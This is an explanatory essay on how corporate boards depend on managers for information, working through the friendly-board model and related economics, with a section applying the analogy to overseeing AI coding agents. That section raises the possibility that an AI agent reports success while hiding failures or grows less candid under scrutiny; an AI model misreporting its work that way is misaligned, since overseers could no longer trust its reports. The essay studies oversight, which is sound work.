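# Corporate boards' dependence on information from management, as a model for overseeing AI agents

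## Why a board that controls a company still depends on its managers for facts

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to govern it. The board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. But most directors of large companies work elsewhere and learn about the company mainly from the chief executive and other managers they supervise. Economists and legal scholars have studied this dependence for decades. One theory holds that chief executives may tell the board less when it scrutinises them more closely, so shareholders sometimes do better with a milder board. A similar problem may now arise with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps and then report on what they did.

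### What a board does

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. Boards of large companies nearly always do the latter. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide to the law, the board's decisions include the long-term business plan and the hiring and firing of executives. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives a longer list in its principles of corporate governance, adding executive pay, annual budgets, large capital spending and acquisitions.

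Directors also give advice, and many mention this side of the job first. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, cite a questionnaire from a 1992 book in which 75% of directors said they set strategy and overall direction. Only 45% mentioned overseeing top management, and 26% mentioned succession or hiring and firing executives. Few of those directors were American, and boards may have become tougher since.

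Economic models of boards define the board's two roles, advising and monitoring, narrowly. A board advises when it helps with a decision that the chief executive still makes, and it monitors when it tries to take a decision away from the chief executive. In ordinary English, by contrast, a person can monitor something just by watching it.

Suppose the chief executive of an industrial pump maker needs the board's approval to buy a smaller competitor for $400 million. A director who has handled acquisitions might advise holding back part of the price until the competitor meets its sales targets, and the chief executive can accept or reject that advice. The board might instead monitor, in the economists' sense of the word, by refusing the purchase or insisting on buying only one factory.

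### How directors learn about the company

A directorship is a part-time job. Directors of public companies told the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) that they spend an average of 242 hours a year on board duties. Another edition of the survey found an average of 321 hours, but in a follow-up that only 95 directors answered. That is six to eight ordinary working weeks a year, which a chief executive works in about two months.

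Directors spend much of that time reading the board pack, a bundle of papers they receive before each meeting on the matters they will discuss. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026) gives the average length of a pack in 2025 as 220 pages. By anecdotal accounts, directors set aside around four hours to read it, which allows a little over a minute a page. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to the underlying surveys were not confident that directors fully read and digest the pack. The guidance comes from a British professional body and a firm that sells board-reporting services, and the firm has an interest in finding fault with long packs.

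Executives supply most of the board papers. A governance team collects them, but its influence over their content varies. One participant in the discussions behind *Effective board reporting* said the team just asks for papers and puts them in the pack. Checking the content, the participant said, is up to the executive who sponsors each paper, who generally has no time to do it. Corporate secretaries, the company officers who organise board meetings, also prepare the agenda at 59% of the organisations in a survey in Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026).

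In *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom*, the legal scholar Nicola Sharpe (2013) divides corporate decisions into five steps: identifying a problem or opportunity, analysing it, choosing a response, approving the response and carrying it out. Outside directors typically join at the approval step. By then, the pump company's managers have chosen the competitor over other businesses they might have bought, forecast its profits and settled on a price. The directors see one finished proposal, but not the alternatives that managers dropped or the forecasts that looked worse.

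Sharpe points out that people who favour a course of action tend to notice evidence for it and discount evidence against it, so even an honest chief executive may believe that a one-sided board pack is fair. Managers may also distort information deliberately. Board Agenda's *Why do most boards work well, notwithstanding the information gap* describes what directors receive as hearsay, because it reaches them through papers, reports and presentations, whereas managers were there when things happened.

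Even deep experience of a company quickly becomes outdated. Howard Schultz built Starbucks, stepped down as its chief executive in 2000 and stayed on as chairman. Sharpe quotes his later admission that he had missed the company's strategic mistakes during those years: "I should have known more."

Directors have sources other than management. The OECD recommends that they have access to the internal auditor and the head of risk management, and that they can hire outside advisers at the company's expense. Auditors, regulators and journalists also uncover information. Adams and colleagues doubt that a board could detect wrongdoing by managers without help from such outsiders. But Sharpe notes that the chief executive often has a say in choosing the company's outside experts, and an auditor who checks the accounts may offer little guidance on whether an acquisition is wise.

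Delaware law accepts that directors must rely on managers, and Section 141 protects those who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The protection has limits, and in its guide, the State of Delaware warns directors to review management's information critically and "not accept it blindly". But it is much harder for directors to question a fact left out of the board papers than a forecast included in them.

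### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it. Rutherford (2002), in *Understanding the Agency Relationship Between Boards of Directors and CEOs*, identifies a company's owners as the principals and the chief executive as their agent, with the board acting for the owners. Treating the board itself as the principal is simpler here. Private information is what one party knows and the other does not. Thomas, Bellin and colleagues, in a management journal, call the gap between the information managers have and what directors see "information asymmetry".

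Suppose the pump company's chief executive has dinner with the competitor's founder and learns that the competitor's largest customer, which accounts for a fifth of its sales, is thinking of leaving. Nobody writes this down. The board pack contains last year's sales, which include that customer's orders, and the directors vote to buy the competitor.

The board had formal control throughout because it had the legal right to say no, but effective control belonged to the chief executive, who knew the one fact that might have changed the vote. A board can therefore have full formal power over a decision and little influence on the outcome.

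Besides withholding facts, managers can influence which facts the company collects. Gregor and Michaeli (2024) study a chief executive who is keen to expand the company and can shape what information it collects about a project, particularly when the project is novel and the directors know little about the field. Instead of hiding a worrying study of the competitor's customers, such a chief executive could make sure that nobody commissions one.

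Ordering the chief executive to disclose everything, with a penalty for silence, may not get the board the facts it needs. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) argues that directors spend little time in the company and may not know what information they need, and that sometimes the chief executive has no useful information either. If the board hears nothing about customers, it can't easily tell whether the chief executive is concealing a problem or unaware of one, so the penalty would also punish chief executives who had nothing to disclose. The threat works better when the truth is likely to come out later, for example if an acquired company soon loses a customer and its founder reveals that the chief executive knew this might happen.

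So the board needs the chief executive to volunteer the bad news. Telling the directors about the customer would bring better advice, perhaps to seek a lower price or delay payment, but it would also give them grounds to cancel a purchase that the chief executive badly wants. Telling them is riskier when the board is more willing to cancel. Adams and Ferreira modeled this tradeoff mathematically. In their model, shareholders sometimes gain from a friendly board, meaning one that is reluctant to act against the chief executive and therefore monitors less.

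A friendly board that hears about the customer may still let the purchase go ahead, in which case its better information does the shareholders little good. In the theory, the gain from hearing more can outweigh the loss from intervening less, but only under conditions that have to be specified. The theory also needs evidence from real companies, because a tradeoff that is plausible on paper may be too small to notice in practice.

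### Three meanings of scrutiny

People who call for more scrutiny of managers, or who warn against it, may have quite different things in mind.

One way for a board to rely less on its managers is to see more of their work itself. The pump company's board could send its own accountants to read the competitor's customer contracts, or talk to the head of sales without the chief executive in the room. Both steps raise observability, which is how much of the agent's work the overseer can see without relying on the agent's own account. Candor means volunteering accurate information that the overseer needs, including unfavourable information. There is no obvious reason why greater observability should make a chief executive less candid, and it could well make them more candid, since there is little point in hiding a problem that the accountants are about to find. But a chief executive who expects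 an inspection might take care to leave less for the inspectors to find.

A board can reject more proposals without learning anything new about any of them. Rejecting proposals is monitoring in Adams and Ferreira's sense, and it creates the tradeoff they describe because a chief executive who expects a veto has a motive to withhold information that might provoke one.

Scrutiny can also mean that an agent loses something by making an accurate but unfavourable report. A chief executive might lose a bonus, a reputation or the job itself. In boardrooms, such losses often come with being overruled. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in a magazine for directors that formally voting down a chief executive is "tantamount to firing the CEO". Adams and Ferreira also assume that chief executives value control for its own sake, so losing a decision hurts them even if nobody else hears of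 it.

However, the board can decide on the purchase separately from how it treats the chief executive for giving the warning. It could cancel the purchase, thank the chief executive for the warning about the customer and pay the year's bonus in full. Or it could approve the purchase and later pass over the chief executive for a raise because the warning made the company look badly prepared. A board can also penalize concealment by dismissing a chief executive who knew about the customer and kept quiet. This kind of strictness makes dishonesty riskier and might encourage candor.

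What a board should do depends on why chief executives withhold information. If they fear a veto, more independent inspection might make up for some of the lost information, and the board would have no reason to look at their work less. If they withhold bad news because it damages their careers, the board could change how it treats executives who report it and still keep its veto. A study that finds tough boards are told less is therefore hard to act on until it is clear what those boards were doing.

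### The same arrangement with an AI agent

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its billing records to a new database. The agent works for six hours, running commands and rewriting code, then reports in one page that the move is complete and every test passed. The person or company that delegated the task is in the position of the board, and the agent is in the position of the chief executive. The overseer can reject the work, order changes or stop using the agent, but most of what the overseer knows about those six hours may come from that one page.

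A board has no complete record of what its chief executive says and does, but an AI agent's work usually leaves a transcript, the stored record of its messages, tool calls and their results. An overseer can often find out whether the agent skipped a test by reading the transcript.

People may not read the information they have. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without close review. This matters because a command can delete data without leaving any sign in the finished code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a product announcement for the company's coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's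 requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, as Anthropic says, and the company was making a case for asking users less often. Both figures measure approvals, and a developer who approves a command without close review may still check the transcript afterwards.

Volume is part of the explanation, as it is with board packs. One developer described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from a few hundred lines of new code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. The study's main subject, an operator with no formal training in software engineering, had an agent build a healthcare platform and could never realistically have read all the code. Experienced people take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large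 technology company, and found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers still took an active part, planning work with their agents and setting limits in advance. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on how much freedom to give coding agents, 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, which is roughly how a board operates.

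The overseer of an AI agent can use all three kinds of scrutiny. The overseer can see more by reading the transcript, and can overrule the agent by rejecting or undoing its work. Penalising honesty is harder to carry over, because an AI agent has no bonus or career to protect, although its training may have rewarded reports of success more than admissions of failure. Two questions therefore need evidence. Do boards that scrutinise harder hear less from their chief executives? And does an AI agent become less candid when its overseer sees more, overrules more or penalises honest reports?

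## The friendly-board model, step by step

Adams and Ferreira published their model in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007. It follows a board and a chief executive through one decision. Each has part of the knowledge needed to decide well, and the chief executive would prefer a slightly different decision from the one the shareholders want. The published equations for a company with a single board match those in the October 2005 working paper.

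Suppose the pump company has settled on buying its competitor for $400 million and must still decide what share of the price to hold back until the competitor meets its sales targets. Holding back too little leaves the company poorly protected if sales fall, but holding back too much may lead the founder to demand a higher price. The chief executive, who badly wants the deal to close, would hold back a little less than the shareholders would like.

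### The order of moves

Shareholders move first. By electing a board, they choose its independence, I, a number between 0 and 1. A low I means a friendly board, whose directors may be reluctant to act because their careers depend on the chief executive.

The chief executive then learns something about the company, a signal that Adams and Ferreira write as θ (theta). Whoever knows θ knows which set of possible projects is worth investigating. In the pump company, θ is the news that the competitor's largest customer is thinking of leaving. With probability c, only the chief executive knows θ and must decide whether to tell the board, but cannot invent a false signal. With probability 1 − c, the directors know θ too, perhaps because the customer has complained in public. So c measures how much the board depends on the chief executive for information.

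Next, the directors investigate, but they have time to look into only one matter. If they know θ, they look in the right place and learn ε (epsilon), the project that is best for shareholders. Otherwise, they learn nothing about ε. Before the results come in, the board also chooses how hard to monitor by picking π, the probability that it will succeed in taking the decision away from the chief executive.

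Last comes the choice of project, y. With probability π the board chooses it. Otherwise the chief executive does, after hearing the board's advice.

### What each party wants

The payoffs are:

- Shareholders: −(y − ε)²
- Chief executive: −(y − ε + g)², plus b if the chief executive keeps control
- Board: −(y − ε)² − π²/2I

In the example, y is the share of the price that the company holds back and ε is the share it ought to hold back. Before anyone investigates, every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Shareholders get their best payoff, zero, when y equals ε. Because the formula squares the gap between them, a gap of 20 percentage points reduces the payoff four times as much as a gap of 10.

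The chief executive's bias is g, so their favourite project is ε − g. With g = 0.05, they always want to hold back five percentage points less than shareholders do. If the right amount is 60% of the price, or $240 million, the chief executive prefers 55%, or $220 million.

The chief executive places a value b on making the decision. Adams and Ferreira include in b both the enjoyment of control for its own sake and the avoidance of practical losses. A chief executive whom the board has publicly overruled may lose the respect of subordinates and look less attractive to other employers.

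Directors want the same project as shareholders, but monitoring has a cost for them of π²/(2I), where π is the level of control they seek and I is the board's independence. This cost rises increasingly fast as they seek more control, and at any given level of control it is lower for a more independent board.

### Why the directors' advice is vague

Suppose the directors know ε but the chief executive has kept control. If the directors state an exact figure, nobody can trust it, because they have a reason to exaggerate. The chief executive will estimate ε and subtract five points, so directors who want to hold back 30% have a reason to say 35%. The chief executive expects this and discounts the figure, which gives the directors a reason to exaggerate further.

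Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through in a conversation like this. Economists call it cheap talk, because the words have no direct effect on either party's payoff and commit nobody to anything. The better-informed party can credibly report only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Advice becomes more informative as the two parties' interests get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such intervals exist, but supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

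The largest possible number of intervals, N, is the smallest whole number that is at least −½ + ½√(1 + 2/g). With g = 0.05, the expression comes to 2.70, so N is 3. The intervals are about 0 to 13%, 13% to 47% and 47% to 100%. In effect, the directors can recommend a small, medium or large holdback. The chief executive takes the middle of the recommended interval, subtracts five percentage points and holds back about 2%, 25% or 68%.

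The directors have no reason to lie about the interval. If the right figure is 30%, truthfully recommending a medium holdback produces 25%, while recommending a large one would produce 68%, which is much further off. At the boundary of 47%, the two recommendations produce figures equally far from the right one.

The uncertainty left after advice is σ² (sigma squared), the average squared distance between ε and the middle of its interval:

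σ² = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3

Without advice there is a single interval and σ² is 1/12, or about 0.0833. With three intervals it is about 0.0159, so advice removes four-fifths of the uncertainty. If g were only 0.02, there would be five intervals and σ² would fall to about 0.0065. Once g reaches ¼, advice conveys nothing. (A footnote in the 2005 working paper puts this limit at 1/12, but the paper's own formula gives ¼.)

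The model also allows outcomes with fewer intervals, or in which the chief executive ignores the talk altogether. Adams and Ferreira follow the usual practice and assume the most informative outcome.

### How hard the board monitors

Consider first a board that knows θ. If it takes control, it chooses exactly ε and shareholders lose nothing. If the chief executive decides after hearing advice, shareholders lose σ² + g² on average. The σ² is there because the chief executive is still partly guessing, and the g² because of the chief executive's bias. Control is therefore worth σ² + g² to an informed board. The board keeps raising π until the cost of a little more monitoring, π/I, equals that gain:

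Informed board: π = I(σ² + g²)

A board that doesn't know θ can do no better than hold back half the price, with an average loss of 1/12. A chief executive without advice would hold back 45%, with an average loss of 1/12 + g². So an uninformed board gains only g² from taking over:

Uninformed board: π = Ig²

If the chief executive shares their information with the board, the executive's chance of losing control rises by Iσ². With a fully independent board (I = 1), it rises from 0.25% to 1.84%.

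This increase depends entirely on advice being imperfect. If the chief executive perfectly understood and believed the directors, σ² would be zero, and an informed board would be no keener to interfere than an uninformed one. The chief executive would then always share information. Adams and Ferreira point out that the model doesn't require directors to be vague on purpose, because honest advice that the chief executive partly misunderstands has much the same effect.

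### When the chief executive tells the board

If the chief executive shares θ, better advice lowers the uncertainty about the project from 1/12 to σ². The price is a higher chance of losing control. Losing control costs the chief executive b, although there is a small consolation, since an informed board that takes over also removes the remaining uncertainty σ². The net cost is b − σ², and the chief executive shares if

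1/12 − σ² ≥ Iσ²(b − σ²)

Solving for I gives the most independent board that the chief executive will still talk to:

I′ = (1/12 − σ²) / (σ²(b − σ²))

If b is no larger than σ², the chief executive always tells the board everything. If b is larger, the chief executive tells the board everything when I is at or below the threshold I′, and nothing when I is above it. The threshold falls as b rises, so a chief executive who cares more about control will share information only with a friendlier board.

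In the example, better advice is worth 0.0674 to the chief executive. When b = 4, the expected loss of control from sharing θ with a fully independent board is only 0.0635, so the chief executive shares it. When b = 8, that loss doubles to 0.127, so the chief executive tells a fully independent board nothing, and the threshold I′ is about 0.53.

The drop at the threshold is abrupt. A board with I = 0.53 hears everything, while one with I = 0.54 hears nothing. A real chief executive could mention that some customers seem unhappy without saying which, but the model doesn't allow partial disclosure.

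### What shareholders choose

Shareholders know how the chief executive will respond, so they compare two boards. One is the most independent board that the chief executive will still tell θ. The other is fully independent, whether or not the chief executive shares θ with it.

With b = 8, the friendly board at I = 0.53 leaves shareholders with an average loss of 0.01825. A fully independent board leaves them with a slightly smaller loss, 0.01809, when it already knows θ, but a much larger one, 0.0858, when only the chief executive knows it. The friendly board therefore increases the loss by about 0.00016 in the first case and reduces it by about 0.0676 in the second. It is the better choice once c exceeds about 0.24%, or roughly one decision in 400.

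Three outcomes are possible in the model, and the example produces all of them as b rises. The figures below use c = 0.3%.

| Value of control, b | Most independent board that is told, I′ | Independence shareholders choose | Does the chief executive share? | Chance that the board takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 (above the maximum of 1) | 1 | Yes | 1.84% |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.53 | Yes | 0.98% |
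| 12 | 0.35 | 1 | No | 1.84% |

At b = 4, shareholders get both an independent board and information from management. At b = 8, they accept a less independent board to keep that information. At b = 12, keeping it would require a board so friendly that shareholders prefer to elect a tough one that relies on what it can learn by itself.

Adams and Ferreira describe the relation between monitoring and b as roughly U-shaped. In the example, monitoring stays at 1.84% until b reaches about 4.25, falls to 0.74% as b approaches 10.6, and then jumps. The jump happens only if the board can usually manage without the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira prove that above some level of c, shareholders never give up on disclosure. In this example that level is only about 0.5%, so a board that depended on its chief executive for even one decision in a hundred would just get friendlier as b rose.

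This pattern makes the theory hard to test. The companies at b = 4 and b = 12 both have fully independent boards that take over equally often, but management tells one board everything and the other nothing. A researcher who counted independent directors could not tell the companies apart. Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards. They suggest testing instead whether independence and monitoring vary with the chief executive's private benefits of control, but warn that those benefits may depend on other features of the company.

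### What the numbers can and cannot show

Monitoring succeeds less than 2% of the time throughout the example because its cost is large relative to the value of control. Even a fully independent board would bear a cost of ½ to be certain of taking control, which is worth only 0.018 to it, so it monitors very little.

A chief executive who faces such a small risk of losing control will stay silent only if they value control very highly. The tipping point, b = 4.25, is about 63 times what better advice is worth to them. The break-even value of c is also tiny, because shareholders lose very little by weakening a board that almost never intervenes.

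Suppose instead that monitoring cost the board a twentieth as much. A fully independent, informed board would then take over about 37% of the time. The chief executive would start withholding information from it once b passed 0.23, a far more plausible value than 4.25. If b were about 0.42, the most independent board that still heard everything would again have I = 0.53, but shareholders would now prefer it only if c exceeded about 4.3%. That threshold is 18 times the earlier one, but still low for directors who learn most of what they know from management.

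The friendly board can do better in both versions, which is enough to support Adams and Ferreira's argument. But the model doesn't show how many companies would do better with a friendly board, or by how much, because that depends on costs that nobody has measured in these units.

### Separate boards for advice and monitoring

In some European countries, including Germany, large companies have two boards. Adams and Ferreira reinterpret their model to cover this arrangement, with one board advising the chief executive and the other monitoring. The chief executive can then confide in the advisers without giving the monitors any more reason to interfere. A rule requiring more independent monitors would therefore do no harm, whereas the same rule for a single board might lead the chief executive to tell the directors less.

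The drawback of having two boards is that the monitors don't hear what the advisers hear. When a chief executive would talk even to a fully independent single board, as at b = 4, that board is the best arrangement because its members have both the facts and the power to intervene. Two boards become attractive when the chief executive wouldn't talk to it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that, where possible, shareholders should be free to choose between the two systems.

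Suppose the monitors learn only what they would have discovered unaided, and leave the decision alone when they know less than the chief executive. In the example, with b = 8, two boards then do better than one friendly board as long as c is below about 47%. If the monitors would be uninformed more often than that, one friendly board does better. The difference is tiny either way, again because monitoring so rarely succeeds.

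The separation also has to hold in practice, because the original problem returns if the chief executive expects the advisers to pass on the news about the customer. A company with a single board can achieve some of this separation by using committees, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that American and British audit committees already do some of a supervisory board's work.

In an extension of the model, Adams and Ferreira let directors have their own preferences about projects. Directors whose preferences are closer to the chief executive's give more precise advice, as Crawford and Sobel's result implies. This gives shareholders a second reason to want a friendly single board, which doesn't depend on the chief executive's fear of losing control. With two boards, shareholders can pick directors whose preferences suit each board's job.

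### Whether chief executives want advice

The theory assumes that chief executives value directors' advice. If advice were useless, σ² would stay at 1/12 whatever the board knew. A chief executive with b above 1/12 would then withhold information from any board that monitored at all. Making the board a little friendlier would not change this, because the board would have nothing to offer in exchange for information.

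Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, tested this part of the theory with a survey. She wrote to all 1,796 directors, chief executives and deputy chief executives of publicly traded Swedish companies who lived in Sweden, and 628 replied. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 6. The 126 chief executives and deputies averaged 4.27 on whether they often ask directors for advice and 5.14 on whether they value directors' input on strategy. Directors agreed slightly less that the chief executive often asks them for advice, averaging 3.96. Some executives may have been polite about their boards, although the survey was anonymous.

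Directors who said the chief executive often consulted them also felt better informed by management. This may be because chief executives share information to get advice. A simpler explanation would be that they both consult and confide in the directors they like. Consistent with that explanation, directors who considered the chief executive a friend reported being asked for advice more often.

Adams found decent evidence in the survey that chief executives want advice, but little on whether the fear of being overruled keeps them from sharing information. Directors who spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy felt slightly less well informed, but the difference was not statistically significant, and evaluating managers is not monitoring in the model's sense.

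### Whether a company could pay for disclosure

Adams and Ferreira rule out contracts for disclosure because it is hard to punish a manager for staying silent. But a company could reward disclosure, or make it less painful, without having to detect silence.

The simplest reward is stock. In their 2003 draft, Adams and Ferreira accept that a chief executive with enough shares would reveal everything, since better advice makes the shares more valuable. But they argue that a company usually sets its chief executive's pay in advance, and that renegotiating it for each unexpected project may cost too much.

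Inderst and Mueller (2005), in *Keeping the Board in the Dark*, study a richer contract. In their model, the chief executive privately learns how well the company is likely to do under their leadership, and can keep the job by hiding bad news. Severance pay makes leaving less painful. The company also pays the chief executive's bonus mainly in the outcomes where it does best, so a chief executive who expects poor results has little to gain by staying and will accept a smaller severance payment. The 2010 version, *CEO Replacement Under Private Information* (Inderst and Mueller, 2010), puts more weight on steep incentive pay and less on severance.

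So the assumption that boards cannot contract for disclosure is too strong as a general rule, but it is not badly wrong. In Inderst and Mueller's model, buying honesty is expensive even under the cheapest contract, and if severance pay is too generous, the chief executive may neglect the job and wait for the payout. The best contract therefore leaves some bad news hidden. The information also differs, because severance pay helps with news that might get the chief executive fired, while the customer who may leave the pump company's competitor threatens only a project.

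Shareholders could also compensate the chief executive for losing a decision. In the example with b = 8, promising to pay 3.75 each time the board takes over would cut the chief executive's net loss to 4.25, and the chief executive would then share information with a fully independent board. If both sides value payoffs in the same units, that promise would cost shareholders about 0.069 on average, but they would gain only 0.00016 from replacing the friendly board with a fully independent one. Unless the chief executive accepted a lower salary in return, a friendly board would be a much cheaper way to get the information.

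Chief executives also have a different fear in the 2003 draft. They worry about being fired, and the board never takes the project decision away from them. Their information doesn't reveal their ability by itself, but it helps directors judge how much of the company's performance came from skill and how much from luck. A chief executive whose job is currently safe has nothing to gain from closer scrutiny, because it can only leave the board's decision unchanged or lead the board to fire them.

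In both versions, a friendly board can be best, but a promise of job security would encourage candor only in the 2003 version.

### Friendliness as a commitment

A board can't get the chief executive to tell it more just by promising not to interfere, because it chooses how hard to monitor after the chief executive has spoken. Once the pump company's directors know about the customer, control is more valuable to them than before, which gives them a strong reason to break the promise. A chief executive who foresees this won't tell them about the customer.

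Shareholders avoid the problem by electing directors who really are reluctant to interfere. Because board membership changes slowly, the chief executive can share bad news and count on those directors still being there, and still being reluctant, afterward.

This works only if shareholders choose the board. Adams and Ferreira admit that in practice shareholders may have little control over who sits on it, but they assume that pressure from large investors and the threat of a takeover push boards towards what shareholders would have chosen. If chief executives pick their own directors instead, a company may end up with a friendly board that does not benefit its shareholders but looks the same from outside as the one in the theory.

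It is also not obvious which directors count as friendly. Managers who sit on the board may be better monitors than outsiders because they know the business. Adams and Ferreira assume that these managers' career concerns outweigh this advantage, because otherwise the ideal board would consist entirely of insiders. Outsiders may also be close to the chief executive, even if they meet every formal test of independence. Adams gives the example of a director and a chief executive who became friends through a shared love of food and wine, a connection that a register of business ties would not show.

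The case for friendly directors weakens if a board has some other way to commit itself in advance. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016), in *Biased Boards*, model boards that can be biased for or against the chief executive. They find that shareholders may want a board biased towards the chief executive when the board cannot commit in advance and the chief executive knows much more than it does. When the board can commit, shareholders gain nothing from that bias, and may even do better with directors biased against the chief executive.

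## Later models, and when a tougher board learns more

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive gets information without effort and decides only whether to share it. Real chief executives also decide how hard to look for information. Ten years before that model, economists had argued that a principal who intervenes too readily discourages the agent from looking. Later models add directors who investigate for themselves, evidence that directors can check, and chief executives who can consult AI in private, and in some of them a tougher board learns more.

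### Intervention and initiative

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a principal and an agent who both put effort into investigating possible projects. If the principal finds out which project suits her best, she picks it, whatever the agent recommends. If she finds out nothing, she approves the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent therefore gets their favourite project only when their investigation succeeds and the principal's fails.

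Let E be the probability that the principal becomes informed, and b the agent's gain from their favourite project. A successful search is then worth an expected (1 − E)b to the agent, so if E rises from 20% to 60%, the agent's reward for looking falls by half. A chief executive who expects the pump company's board to choose its own acquisition most of the time has less reason to spend months searching for one.

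Checking reduces initiative when nobody yet knows the right answer and the agent needs a reason to find it. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of embezzlement and tax evasion, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better.

Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997), in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, apply similar reasoning to a company's owners. Tight shareholder control may be best once a manager has done the work, but a manager who expects it shows less initiative beforehand. They conclude that spreading shares among many owners, which leaves managers more freedom, has benefits as well as costs.

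A chief executive who loses initiative gathers less information, which is a different problem from withholding it. A board that inspected the files might find a note the chief executive had withheld. But if the chief executive never had dinner with the competitor's founder, and so never heard the news about the customer, the files would contain no record of it.

Aghion and Tirole separately consider whether an agent will share information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. An agent whom the principal can overrule weighs how much they would enjoy the principal's favourite project against how likely they are to find their own. If a chief executive values the board's favourite acquisition 70% as much as their own favourite, they will help the board as long as their chance of finding their own is below 70%. Above that, they prefer an ignorant board. So the power to overrule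 reduces disclosure when the two sides want very different things, but not when they broadly agree.

### Directors who investigate for themselves

In Adams and Ferreira's model, directors can investigate only if they know where to look. In *Biased Boards*, by Baldenius and colleagues, directors can uncover the truth without the chief executive's help if they work hard enough. Because the board also makes every decision, a "friendly" board here means one that shares some of the chief executive's taste for large investments. An antagonistic board wants to invest less than shareholders do, perhaps because its directors represent lenders or fear for their reputations.

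The ideal investment in the model is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The chief executive has a private signal that is correct with probability q, but can lie about it, and wants to invest more than shareholders would by an amount b. In this version of cheap talk, the chief executive tells the truth if their bias differs from the board's by no more than q − ½. Otherwise, the board learns nothing from what they say.

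When q = 0.7 and b = 0.25, the largest workable gap is 0.2, so an unbiased board hears nothing useful, while a board with a bias of 0.05 hears everything. With the cost of investigation that Baldenius and colleagues use in their illustrations, and with directors' shareholdings set at the best level for each board, the friendly board's investigation succeeds 19% of the time and the unbiased board's 54%. The friendly directors investigate less because they have less left to find out. Shareholders still do better with them, but only by about 2%. Once b exceeds about 0.30, a board friendly enough to hear the truth would invest too much, so shareholders prefer an unbiased one.

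The answer changes when the chief executive is poorly informed. If q is 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, and b is 0.04, the chief executive would tell an unbiased board everything, but the information would not be very useful. Shareholders then prefer a board just antagonistic enough that the chief executive stops sharing information, because directors who expect no help investigate a little harder and succeed 54% of the time instead of 52%. Shareholders gain well under 0.1%.

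So the best board is mildly friendly when the chief executive knows a lot and mildly antagonistic when they know little, although for many values of b it is unbiased. Antagonistic directors never hear more from the chief executive, so if they learn more overall, they do so through their own work. In their later summary of the research, Baldenius and colleagues predict less friendly boards where directors can get information easily. Outside directors with a few weeks a year for the job probably can't.

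Directors can also set rules before the chief executive speaks, such as a spending limit below which the chief executive decides alone. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2021), in *The value of board commitment*, find that such rules bring some of the chief executive's information into the decision even when a conversation would not. But directors who get information this way have less reason to investigate, so the rules can hurt shareholders if the chief executive's information is poor.

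### Paying the chief executive in shares

Another way to narrow the gap is to change what the chief executive wants. Suppose their bias comes from weighing the pleasure of running a bigger company against the value of their shares. In the example with b = 0.25, giving them a quarter more shares would cut the bias to 0.20. They would then tell an unbiased board everything, so the board would not need friendly directors to get the information.

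They would also cost the other shareholders money, as friendly directors do by investing too much. Baldenius and colleagues find that shareholders who want better communication often use a mix of the two. Researchers have tended to see friendly boards and generous pay together as a sign that managers are enriching themselves. In the model, shareholders can have good reason to choose the same combination, so it is harder to tell from pay and board membership alone whether a company is badly run.

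In *The Many Dials of Corporate Governance*, Chen, Guay and Lambert (2019) model a manager who knows one of the two facts needed to judge a project. Directors can discover the other only if the manager discloses the first, but disclosure also lets a strong board punish the manager for pursuing a bad project. Owning company stock makes the manager more willing to disclose, as in Adams and Ferreira's 2003 draft. When directors have enough expertise, the best arrangement therefore combines closer monitoring with more stock for the manager. A company might be able to toughen its board without losing information if it changed the chief executive's pay at the same time.

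### When silence counts as bad news

Cheap talk models assume that directors cannot check what management tells them. In his 1981 paper *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom showed how much the outcome changes when they can.

Suppose the pump company's chief executive wants approval for the acquisition and has a survey of the competitor's customers. The survey shows what share of sales is secure, which could be anything from 0 to 100% with equal probability. The directors know that the survey exists, and the chief executive can withhold it but not fake it. If silence revealed nothing, directors who didn't see the survey would assume 50%, so any chief executive with a better figure would show it. Silence would then mean a figure below 50%, or 25% on average, so anyone with more than 25% would show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only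 a chief executive with the worst possible survey has nothing to gain by showing it.

A tough board has an advantage here because unravelling works only if directors assume the worst about a purchase proposed without a survey and refuse it. A friendly board that would approve the purchase anyway gives the chief executive no reason to produce a survey.

Unravelling often fails, for several reasons:

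- **The evidence may not exist.** Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that an agent can hide bad news if others think the agent may simply have none. If directors believe there is a 90% chance that the chief executive has a survey, any result below about 24% stays hidden. If they believe the chance is only 50%, the cutoff rises to about 41%.
- **Disclosure may be costly in itself.** A survey might show that the chief executive neglected an obvious problem. They may then prefer to lose the deal.
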